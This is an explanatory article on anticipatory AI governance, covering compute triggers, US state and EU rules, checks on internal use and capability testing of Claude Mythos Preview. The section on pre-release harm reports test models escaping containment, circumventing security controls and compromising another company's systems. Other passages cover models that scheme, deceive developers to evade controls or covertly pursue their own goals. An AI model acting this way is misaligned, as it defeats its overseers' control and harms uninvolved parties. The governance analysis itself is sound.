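# Anticipatory AI Governance: Capability Assessments, Pre-Deployment Testing and International Treaties

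## What anticipatory instruments are and why governments use them

Anticipatory AI governance is the effort to find and limit an artificial intelligence system's dangers before it does harm and, where possible, before anyone outside the company that built it can use it. Governments do this with anticipatory instruments, which are rules, tests and agreements that address a risk before it causes harm. Most of these instruments concern frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time, though each law defines them differently. A single general-purpose model can hold a conversation, write software and answer questions about chemistry, so its developer cannot list in advance everything people will do with it.

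Two public bodies do much of the government testing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests frontier models for national security risks under agreements with their developers. NIST's newest notices use the abbreviation CAISSI, apparently a new name for the same centre. The UK AI Security Institute does similar work for the British government. It also houses the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review for policymakers, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

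### The control dilemma

The case for acting early, and the main difficulty with it, both go back to David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), Collingridge argued that a society can easily change a young technology but does not yet know what harm it will do. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote Collingridge on the problem with waiting: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". One of his examples was the car. In 1908 a government could have altered the design or use of cars with little trouble, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution. By the time the pollution was obvious, cities had grown up around driving.

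Edward Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016) describes the Collingridge dilemma as a tension between knowledge and control. People learn what a technology does by using it at scale, but that use also creates companies, workers and customers with a stake in leaving it alone. Parson finds the tension real but less severe than Collingridge's strongest wording implies. Industrial countries have managed many new technologies well, often because the technologies caused harm in familiar ways. A new engine, for example, still emits known pollutants whose effects chemists can predict. Governments have struggled more where the mechanism of harm was new, where the harm depended on how people would respond to the technology, or where the capability was diffuse and hard to define. General-purpose AI has all three features to some degree, so there is reason to expect the dilemma to make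 it hard to govern.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in governing AI. Capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects arrives slowly. Governments may impose useless or harmful rules if they act too soon, or leave people exposed to harm if they wait for proof.

The remedies that Genus and Stirling collect from Collingridge's book are mostly ways for governments to stay able to change course, rather than simply to predict better. They include keeping several technical options open, preferring designs that tolerate mistakes, and stopping a technology from becoming too entrenched to alter. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with these remedies. The remedies matter a good deal for AI because they give a government something to do when its forecasts are poor.

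The phrase "anticipatory governance" became common in debates about nanotechnology. David Guston, in *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), defines it as a capacity, spread broadly through society, to manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". Its three components are foresight, public engagement, and integration, in which social scientists and engineers work on the technology together. Critics objected that nanotechnology was too indistinct to govern, that the public knew almost nothing about it, and that scholars who joined in became complicit in the scientists' hubris. Guston replies only that including people whom earlier decisions had left out can help with the problem of governing technology, though it may not solve it.

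The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, turned the idea into advice for ministries in its *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024). The non-binding framework urges governments to move from managing risks to "getting ahead" of technology. It has five elements: guiding values, strategic intelligence (such as scanning for early signs of new technologies), engagement with the people affected, adaptable regulation, and international cooperation. AI policy has borrowed this aim but focuses more narrowly on what a particular model can do and who may use it.

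### How developers train, test, use and release a model

A developer first collects and cleans an enormous amount of text, images and other data. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run the data through the model for weeks or months and adjust its weights, the numerical settings that determine its output, until it reproduces the patterns in the data. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in this process, is a common measure of its scale. Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge. Engineers then refine it in post-training by supplying worked examples, rewarding good answers, penalising bad ones, and testing between rounds until the model meets their specifications. Finally, they build a product around the model, with a chat window, filters against harmful requests, and software that lets the model browse the web or run code.

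The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent improvements in AI have come increasingly from post-training and from giving models more computing power while they work on an answer. A model can therefore keep improving after pre-training ends, and a regulator who tests it only then may miss much of what it can later do.

Developers often use a model internally before they release it, and sometimes never release it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that employees, unlike customers, may run "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let a model read the company's code or launch new training runs. Outsiders have no user complaints, press coverage or independent research to judge this use by. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar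 concern that companies increasingly use their most capable models to automate AI research, with little external oversight. Kwon and Casper quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company's model Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude", so internal decisions that regulators don't see can affect the models later released to the public.

Developers release models in two main ways. Some keep the weights closed, run the model on computers they control and give users access over the internet, so they can watch for abuse, add safeguards or withdraw the model. Others publish the weights, which lets anyone download and modify the model. This greatly benefits researchers and smaller companies, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, and its users can remove the safeguards.

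A government can act at each stage. It can control access to chips before training, call for tests during post-training, require reports on internal use, forbid a release, or collect accident reports afterwards. But the stages overlap and repeat, so "before release" is less definite than it sounds. Kwon and Casper argue that AI rules still rely on assumptions from product regulation, in which development ends before sale begins and legal duties start at the point of sale.

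### Six kinds of instrument

| Instrument | AI example | What officials must know in advance | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting and early warning | Capability forecasts in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Which trends deserve watching | Nothing directly; it gives others time to prepare |
| Capability assessment | CAISI's tests of unreleased models | Which dangerous abilities to look for, and how to draw them out | Nothing by itself; a bad result may persuade a developer to add safeguards or wait |
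| Disclosure duties | California's SB 53, which requires confidential summaries of the risks of internal use | Which developers to cover and which facts to ask for | Concealment, though not the activity itself |
| Testing duties | EU rules under which developers must reassess the riskiest general-purpose models after a material change in capabilities | Which models to cover and what counts as an adequate test | Lawful release of an untested model |
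| Licensing or blocking power | The US export order of June 2026 against Anthropic | How much danger justifies a refusal | Training, use or release, as far as the law reaches |
| Treaties | The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI | Which limits states will accept and how to check on them | Conduct in other countries, if their governments comply |

Capability assessments are already routine. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* put the total at more than 40 by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently provide versions with reduced or no safeguards so that testers can measure what the model can do, not just how well it refuses. The agreements aim at "voluntary product improvements", so the developer decides whether to act on a worrying result.

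Legal duties put more pressure on developers but still leave much to their judgement. Kwon and Casper describe European rules under which the developer decides what counts as a material change. International law is weaker still. In *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, Ebner, Jamal and colleagues identify the Council of Europe convention of September 2024 as the first binding treaty on AI. It requires its parties to keep AI activities consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which falls short of limiting dangerous capabilities. Agreements that set such limits on other technologies have a mixed record.

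Governments need more knowledge to use the more restrictive instruments. A mistaken forecast does little harm, and a legislature can repeal a reporting duty that turns out to be pointless. But an official who blocks a release has to judge that the model is too dangerous when, by Collingridge's reasoning, evidence is scarcest. The milder instruments can supply some of that evidence, which is a good argument for starting with them.

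### The case for reacting instead

Governments can also wait and respond. Liability law makes those who cause harm pay for it, which gives them a reason to take care. Incident response means detecting a failure, containing it and repairing the damage. Resilience, a society's capacity to absorb a shock and keep functioning, combines anticipation and response, since people have to build it before the shock comes but do not have to predict which model will cause it.

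*AI as Normal Technology* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) makes resilience the main defence against catastrophic risks from AI. It draws on the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who sort the ways of governing new technology into risk analysis and precaution, which come before harm, and liability and resilience, which come mostly after. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with them that the first two suit AI badly, because no one can establish the risks before people use the system. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from millions of past cases, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes or a precise model of how one would unfold, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

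They argue that tests before release do not close the gap. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own validation but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions relied in effect on doctors having already suspected an infection. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, which its developers had evidently not anticipated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though far more supportive of early action, also finds that performance in pre-release tests across the field does not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in practice.

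Narayanan and Kapoor also think that restricting access to powerful models is a brittle defence. The knowledge needed to build such models is widespread and the cost keeps falling, so enforcement has to become steadily more intrusive. If a government relies on a few companies to restrict a capability, a single theft or cheaper training method defeats the restriction, and no other defence is ready. Resilience puts defences where attacks occur. Laboratories that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and hospitals can find and fix software vulnerabilities, whether or not the attacker used AI.

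Another political objection is that a state strains its own legitimacy when it restricts what people may build because of predictions that reasonable people reject. In a 2026 sequel, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan recall how the US government tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and later administrations undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

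They favour several anticipatory instruments, including early-warning systems, transparency requirements and protection for whistleblowers. They consider voluntary testing before release a fairly mild intervention that could give defenders more time, but they object to licensing and other limits on who may have a model. They acknowledge a weakness in their own programme, which is that resilience needs money and coordination from many public bodies, and the US federal government has so far delivered little of either. Until that resilience is built, it is not a reason to drop the defences that already exist.

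### Harms that leave no time to correct

Reacting to harm works when a society survives its first mistakes in good enough shape to learn from them, a condition Parson makes explicit. Countries put millions of dirty cars on the road and cleaned them up later, which worked only because the environment did not suddenly collapse in the meantime. Liability has the same limit, since a court can order compensation for a faulty product but no company could pay for the damage caused by a pandemic.

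Some AI risks may fail Parson's condition. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. If such a model has open weights, its release cannot be undone. The speed of the response also matters. A company can often send out a software patch within days, whereas a new vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute. The case for resilience is therefore stronger for cyberattacks than for engineered pathogens. Kapoor and Narayanan would answer that a biological attack still requires materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can guard those. Governments can do so, but whether that would be enough depends on how much of the difficulty AI removes, which testing would have to measure.

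Some advocates of early action think that even testing a model before release is too late. In the Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development*, David Janků points out that a dangerous model already exists while its developer is testing it. Thieves may copy it, or it may spread by accident, as Meta's LLaMA model did. Janků wants governments to define some kinds of system as too risky to build and to demand safety guarantees before development starts. This would cover the period between training and release, but it would make the knowledge problem as hard as possible, because officials would have to judge a model that nobody has yet built or tested.

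The irreversibility argument justifies accepting some false alarms, but a government cannot use it to decide which alarms to believe. Delaying a release also achieves little unless somebody uses the time. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models trail the frontier by a few months at most, so holding back a release may give hospitals, software companies and health agencies only that long to prepare. That may be enough if defenders can repair a weakness in a few months, but if the repair would take years, the delay would have to cover other developers and other countries too.

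## Deciding which models to examine, and at what stage

Testing a model closely takes skilled people, time and the developer's cooperation, so governments have to choose which models to test. Legislators do this by setting a trigger, a measurable condition that brings a model or its developer under the rules. They also have to decide when the developer's duties begin, which limits the triggers they can use, because a developer can calculate whether a model will meet some triggers before training starts, but has to test the finished model for others.

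### Training compute as a trigger

The European Union selects models mainly by training compute. Its AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the European market. Under Article 51, regulators presume that a model is this capable once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or ten trillion trillion calculations.

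Three US states set the threshold ten times higher. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their heavier duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's act amends the state's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. When Illinois's governor signed the state's act in July 2026, only a handful of models exceeded the 10²⁶ threshold. Analysts expected about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

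The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how a developer should work out its figure. For many large language models, one multiplication is enough:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and the tokens are the words and word fragments in its training data. The six is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token, with two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the weight. The rule suits "dense" models, in which every weight takes part in processing every token.

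Training a model with 200 billion parameters (2 × 10¹¹) on 15 trillion tokens (1.5 × 10¹³) takes 6 × 2 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is above the European threshold, but the model would need more than five times as much computing to reach the American one.

A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed it achieves. Nvidia's H100 has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. Running at half that speed, 10,000 of them would finish the same training in about 42 days.

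Both methods produce an estimate before training ends, which is the main argument for using compute. The European Commission accepts estimates within 30 per cent, partly because developers may have to make them early. When the EU rules began to apply in August 2025, the Commission expected even companies that were only planning a model above the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to notify it within two weeks. The 30 per cent margin matters near the threshold, because a model estimated at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have used slightly more than 10²⁵.

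California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The Legislature told it to aim for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. A compute threshold is simple and can be applied before training, but it is harder for outsiders to verify because they need the developer's chip records or a reliable account of the model's size and data. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold excludes universities and most small companies without a separate exemption.

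### How a capable model can stay under the line

Suppose the developer now trains a smaller model, with 20 billion parameters, on 10 trillion tokens that its large model generated. This is a form of distillation, which passes much of a large model's ability to a cheaper one. Training the smaller model takes 6 × 2 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eighth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the American one.

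The European guidelines close part of this gap. A developer that keeps its generated training data private must also count the computing used to generate that data, including any it discarded. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so 10 trillion tokens from the large model add 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That brings the smaller model's total to 5.2 × 10²⁴, still below the threshold. The total would exceed the threshold only if the large model generated more than about 2.2 tokens for every one the developer kept. The developer may leave out the computing used to train the large model and to generate any publicly accessible data.

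New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's own computing cost more than $5 million, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The definitions in the 2026 amendment contain no such clause. Even the original version would have missed the smaller model in this example, because the large model it was distilled from used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training.

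Compute thresholds can also understate the effect of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and engineers reward the attempts that succeed. A well-chosen round may add far more of a dangerous skill than the same amount of pre-training, but the thresholds count every operation equally. Developers cannot leave most of this training out of the total, because the three state laws count it explicitly and the European guidelines count all computing that directly adjusts the model's weights, though not the training of the auxiliary models that score the attempts. Even so, the large model in the example could undergo another 8.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning, more than four times its original training, before it reached the American threshold.

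A different company may do the extra training if the model has open weights. In the EU, that company takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For the large model, a third is 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or five times the smaller model's total training compute.

The compute triggers in these laws do not count the computing a model uses to answer a question. At about two operations per parameter, the large model needs 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token it writes. If it works through a problem for a million tokens instead of a thousand, it uses a thousand times as much computing and may solve a problem it would otherwise have failed, but its training figure stays the same. As developers rely more on computing at the time of use, a count of training operations leaves out more of what makes a model capable.

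People who defend compute triggers can accept all this, because they use the count to decide which models to examine first, at a stage when nobody can measure anything better. The AI Act also lets the Commission designate a model that falls below the threshold but has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. That would work for the smaller model in the example, provided someone noticed it. The American state laws have no such procedure in their definitions, so this defence is weaker there.

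### Which way to move the line

Legislators in both places expected their thresholds to become outdated. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend them when necessary, in light of developments "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are a reason to lower the thresholds, because a developer can reach a given level of ability with fewer operations. But cheaper computing lets many more companies cross them, including some well behind the leaders, which is a reason to raise them.

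The right threshold therefore depends on what the law is for. Officials should raise it as the frontier moves if they want to watch the few most advanced developers, but not if they want to catch any model that can help someone make a weapon, because such a model stays dangerous after better ones appear.

The European debate has so far been mostly about raising the threshold. France and Germany pushed for this to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, was among the experts who supported a revision and a way for developers to rebut the presumption. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission had still not committed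 to a change, although tens of models were about to exceed the threshold. A rebuttal procedure would help the developer of a harmless model above the threshold, but it would do nothing about dangerous models below it.

### Measuring the capability and letting officials designate

Officials can test what a model can do instead of relying on a proxy. The US government chose this approach for cyberattack capabilities in June 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), links the decision to Mythos, a model that Anthropic released to a restricted group in April. Mythos could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and the White House briefly considered having the government review the most capable models before release.

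The resulting order was milder. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models perform well enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order contains no compute figure. Developers may ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies, and may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Both steps are voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

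This trigger would catch the smaller model in the example if it were good at hacking, however little computing it took. It would also leave alone a huge model with no talent for it. But it has several drawbacks:

- Officials need a working model to test, so the trigger cannot apply before training.
- The benchmark covers only cyber abilities. A model could be mediocre at hacking and still give useful help with a pathogen.
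- Because the benchmark is classified, a company may struggle to predict the result, though the agencies may share assessments with developers.
- A developer that never asks may never receive a designation.

Capability tests can also understate what a model can do, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one.

Letting officials add models to the list by judgement also carries a political risk, because they could do so out of favouritism or under pressure. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would have an agency review the criteria at least once a year, with procedural and judicial safeguards against "overbroad discretion". It proposes starting with compute and perhaps adding a capability threshold later, since the amount of computing needed to train a dangerous model may fall. That order makes sense because officials can use compute to identify which models to test while those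 models are still in training, and then use the test results to decide how strictly to treat them.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

The three state laws apply a revenue test only to developers that have crossed the compute threshold, so the test reduces the number of companies with heavier duties and never extends those duties to more models. California's legislators wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but they acknowledged in the same bill that these companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need another law.

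Revenue is also a poor guide to who can build a dangerous model, because a start-up can raise billions from investors and train a leading model before it has sold anything. New York's original bill would have covered such a company by defining large developers by their spending, with a threshold of $100 million in computing for frontier models. The amendment replaced this with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Anthropic proposes covering developers that build models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a start-up that spends heavily before it has revenue, but not a small laboratory that made a dangerous model cheaply.

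| Rule | What brings a model in | Large model (1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP) | Smaller model (1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, high-impact capabilities, or designation | Presumed to be covered | Only through its capabilities or by designation |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Outside | Outside |
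| Anthropic's proposal | More than 10²⁵ FLOP and a large developer | Covered if the developer is large enough | In the same developer's risk reports, if it offers the model to customers |
| Executive Order 14409 | Score on a classified cyber benchmark | Depends on the score | Depends on the score |

A more thorough alternative is to regulate the company itself. Once a developer is large enough, the law would cover how it trains, stores, tests and uses all its models, whatever their individual size. Much of the danger arises at the company level. A company may use one model to write another's training data, keep the weights of several on the same network, and let its agents edit the code that trains the next one. Regulating the company can also avoid the need, under a rule about single models, to decide whether each updated version is a new model. It would cover both models in the earlier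 example if one developer made them.

Some proposals partly address which models to examine and when. The risk reports that Anthropic wants would cover every model a developer offers to customers, plus any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. A California bill of December 2026, SB 27, would require developers to publish monthly figures on how they divide their computing among research, customers and reducing risk. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that outsiders would have to verify the figures. Because the figures would cover a whole company, they would be of little use for assessing any single model.

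The main weakness of company rules is that dangerous models may come from smaller companies. If an unrelated start-up distils the large model by paying for access and collecting its answers, company rules miss the resulting model, just as compute thresholds do. A test based on the previous calendar year's revenue can also miss a fast-growing company, and a developer could split itself up to stay under the limit, which is why the state laws include affiliates' revenue. A large company with many harmless products may have to document all of them. On balance, company rules seem best for security and internal practice, where the risk comes from the company's conduct. Governments would still need a way to designate individual models from developers the rules don't cover.

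### Before training

At the earliest stage, officials know how much computing power a developer plans to use but can only guess what the model will be able to do, so the checks at that stage are closer to registration than to testing. The EU's early notification is one example. Another is a provision in a version of the Illinois bill that barred large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state after January 1, 2027 without a current disclosure statement on file.

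An official can still check some things properly at this point. Security is the best example, because the official can examine a developer's defences against theft without knowing anything about the finished model. Anthropic points out that good safeguards at release are not enough if someone can steal or secretly copy the model. The weights exist from the first day of training, so the developer needs those defences in place by then.

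The Centre for Future Generations wants to ban some kinds of system in advance, but such a ban would have to rest on forecasts alone. Some draft treaties would instead cap training compute, which is at least easy to state. But a cap would have all the gaps of a compute trigger, and a mistake would be more serious because the developer would lose the model instead of having to submit it for testing.

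### Before release, and what a release rule misses

Release is the natural point for a check because the model is finished, its safeguards are in place, and testers can examine what customers will get. The release date is also hard to hide. Many rules therefore start at release. California, for example, requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new frontier model.

A model's test results do not stay valid indefinitely. According to the Centre for Future Generations, researchers removed a language model's safeguards with a few training examples, for as little as $200. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both found that adding tools and supporting software could give a model dangerous abilities it had lacked. Earlier tests would be even less relevant for models that keep learning after release. A rule that requires testing before release therefore also needs to require new tests after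 major changes.

A larger gap is that models can cause harm before release. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers and had no part in the test. Goli Mahdavi, a partner at the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, told Newsweek that hundreds of AI agents had coordinated and circumvented security controls, though this is a lawyer's summary and not a technical account. A law that applied only at release would not have governed how OpenAI contained the models or what access it gave them.

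The models escaped from a test, so requiring a test before internal use would not necessarily have prevented the incident. A rule for this stage also has to cover the testing itself, including how well the developer isolates the test computers and who can shut them down.

Reporting rules may also miss such cases. Under California's law, losing control of a model is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company that hurt nobody might meet neither definition.

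European law is less settled on unreleased models. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) nonetheless argues that models a company never releases may fall under the Act. In October, Euronews described incidents inside AI laboratories as the first test of enforcement (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

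### Before internal use

Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, has made the most detailed case for a check at this point. Its paper *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) gives two main reasons for concern. A model that secretly pursues its own goals could gain access and resources while helping to build its successors. A company that automated its research could also gain enormous power before the public or the government noticed. Both dangers could arise without a release, and a company might never release its best model.

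Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the US and the EU and found that, in most of them, "deploy" could be read to include use inside the company. California's law is hard to read that way because it defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. The legislature dealt with internal use separately, through confidential summaries of the developer's own risk assessments. New York and Illinois did the same.

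In other dangerous industries, governments commonly step in well before a product goes on sale. Stix and colleagues reviewed the rules for seven kinds of product and focused on pathogens and toxins, new chemicals, and new pesticides, because harm from these can spread quickly, widely and irreversibly, as harm from AI might. In all three, they found requirements to assess and reduce risks, to give safety information to selected people, and to limit who inside an organisation may handle the material.

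American law has examples of each kind. A laboratory must register with the government before possessing certain dangerous pathogens. A manufacturer must notify the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days before making a new chemical, although small quantities for research are exempt. A company needs an experimental permit to test an unregistered pesticide on more than a small area of land. In each case the duty begins when the dangerous thing exists, or when people start to use it on some scale, regardless of when it is first sold.

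The comparison is useful but imprecise, because a flask of bacteria has a clear owner and location, whereas a developer may produce a new version of a model every few days and try each one briefly. Requiring a full assessment before anyone used a version would greatly slow research and prevent the developer from running the tests on which the assessment depends. A rule modelled on the exemption for small research quantities of chemicals could avoid this. A developer could test a new version freely inside a sealed environment but would need a completed assessment before it gave the model to most of its staff, connected it to the internet or let it change the company's code. California's law partly reflects this idea by requiring large developers to describe how they review their safeguards before they decide to use a model "extensively internally".

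Stix and colleagues similarly recommend that developers test a model for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals its makers did not intend, before using it internally. They also recommend that developers give different employees different levels of access and share a safety document about the model with selected staff and government agencies. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders know little about current internal use. For now, that makes it hard to say how much such checks would cost or how often they would find anything.

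Two California bills would turn the idea into law. AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would require developers to assess and address severe threats before internal use as well as before release, Newsweek reports. Those threats include recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. SB 27, which is narrower, would let the state's emergency services office delay or limit the internal use of models that automate AI research. It would not affect ordinary coding assistants if officials could distinguish them from such models, which may be difficult when a company uses the same model to write both routine software and training code.

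Both bills could conflict with federal law. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress that has not been formally introduced, would override for three years state laws on AI model development. If Congress passed it as written, it could block some of California's proposed checks on internal use. The June order, however, provides only for voluntary access before a developer shares a model with trusted partners.

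## Assessing dangerous capabilities before release

Once a rule has picked out a model, developers and government testers carry out a capability assessment, a structured attempt to measure the model's abilities, especially the dangerous ones. Developers report their tests of a model in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking ability helped prompt the June executive order, runs to about 245 pages and shows the whole procedure in unusual detail.

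### From a feared harm to a conclusion

Testers begin with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm and how the AI would help them. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. In one, people with basic technical training make an existing type of weapon. In the other, an expert team with moderate resources makes a new weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

The testers then identify the ability that the harm depends on. People copying a known weapon would need reliable guidance through published knowledge, which a typical expert could give. A team inventing a new weapon would need original scientific judgement, so Anthropic asked whether the model's work was comparable to that of a top research team.

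A capability threshold defines how much of this ability is too much. Anthropic's policy sets the threshold at a model that can "significantly help" the people in question. The company admits that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models have already crossed the threshold for new weapons, because they make almost any scientist more productive. It meant something closer to constant access to a world-leading expert, and says it will probably revise the policy. Wording this loose lets a developer decide what the threshold means after seeing the results, so a regulator would do better to define it by a measurable outcome.

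It would be unethical to test whether a model helps people build a weapon by letting them build one, so testers use proxy tasks, which are safer tasks that draw on the same abilities. Anthropic used automatically marked questions, long multi-step exercises, probing by outside experts (red teaming), and uplift trials, which measure how much better people do a task when they have the model. Every proxy leaves something out. For example, a written plan does not show whether its author could carry it out.

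Elicitation means trying to draw out everything the model can do. Anthropic tested a version without trained-in refusals, gave it search and research tools, rewrote the prompts after studying the model's failures, and usually let it reason at length before answering. For each automated test, the company reported the highest score that any version of the model achieved. The expert probing and uplift trials took longer, so Anthropic ran them on an earlier version whose automated scores were similar.

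A score also needs a baseline, such as the performance of experts or of people who have only the internet. Anthropic measures how much its models help with biology compared with the tools available in 2023. If it compared each model with the previous year's instead, each release could seem to add only a little help even as the total grew very large.

Finally, the testers decide what to conclude from the results. In the trials on new weapons, no participant produced a plan without critical shortcomings, and experts found the model poor at telling feasible ideas from infeasible ones. Anthropic concluded that the model was below its threshold for new weapons. On known weapons, the company found it "hard to be confident" either way and applied its strongest safeguards anyway. This is reasonable, because a developer that already has good safeguards can apply them without knowing exactly how capable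 the model is, but would need far better evidence to justify leaving them off.

### The cyber assessment of Mythos Preview

Anthropic's cyber testing of Mythos Preview shows how quickly a model can outgrow existing tests. The model solved each of 35 challenges from Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles, in all ten attempts, so Anthropic no longer considers the set informative. CyberGym, a harder test, involves reproducing 1,507 known vulnerabilities in real open-source software. Mythos Preview reproduced 83 per cent with one attempt at each, compared with 67 per cent for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6.

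The largest jump came in writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a vulnerability. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic made this into a formal test of 250 trials, and Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably. But nearly every success relied on the same two flaws, and the test left out some of the browser's main defences. When Anthropic removed those two flaws from the test, the model still did better than its predecessors.

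The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level puzzles that no model could complete before April 2025. The Institute also built The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps to take full control. It estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

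The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. The Institute therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended networks. It concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended networks to which the model already had access.

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it offered access to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. The company states that its safety framework did not require this decision, so different managers could have released the model under the same framework. Anthropic's staff had been using early versions since February 24, after a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour.

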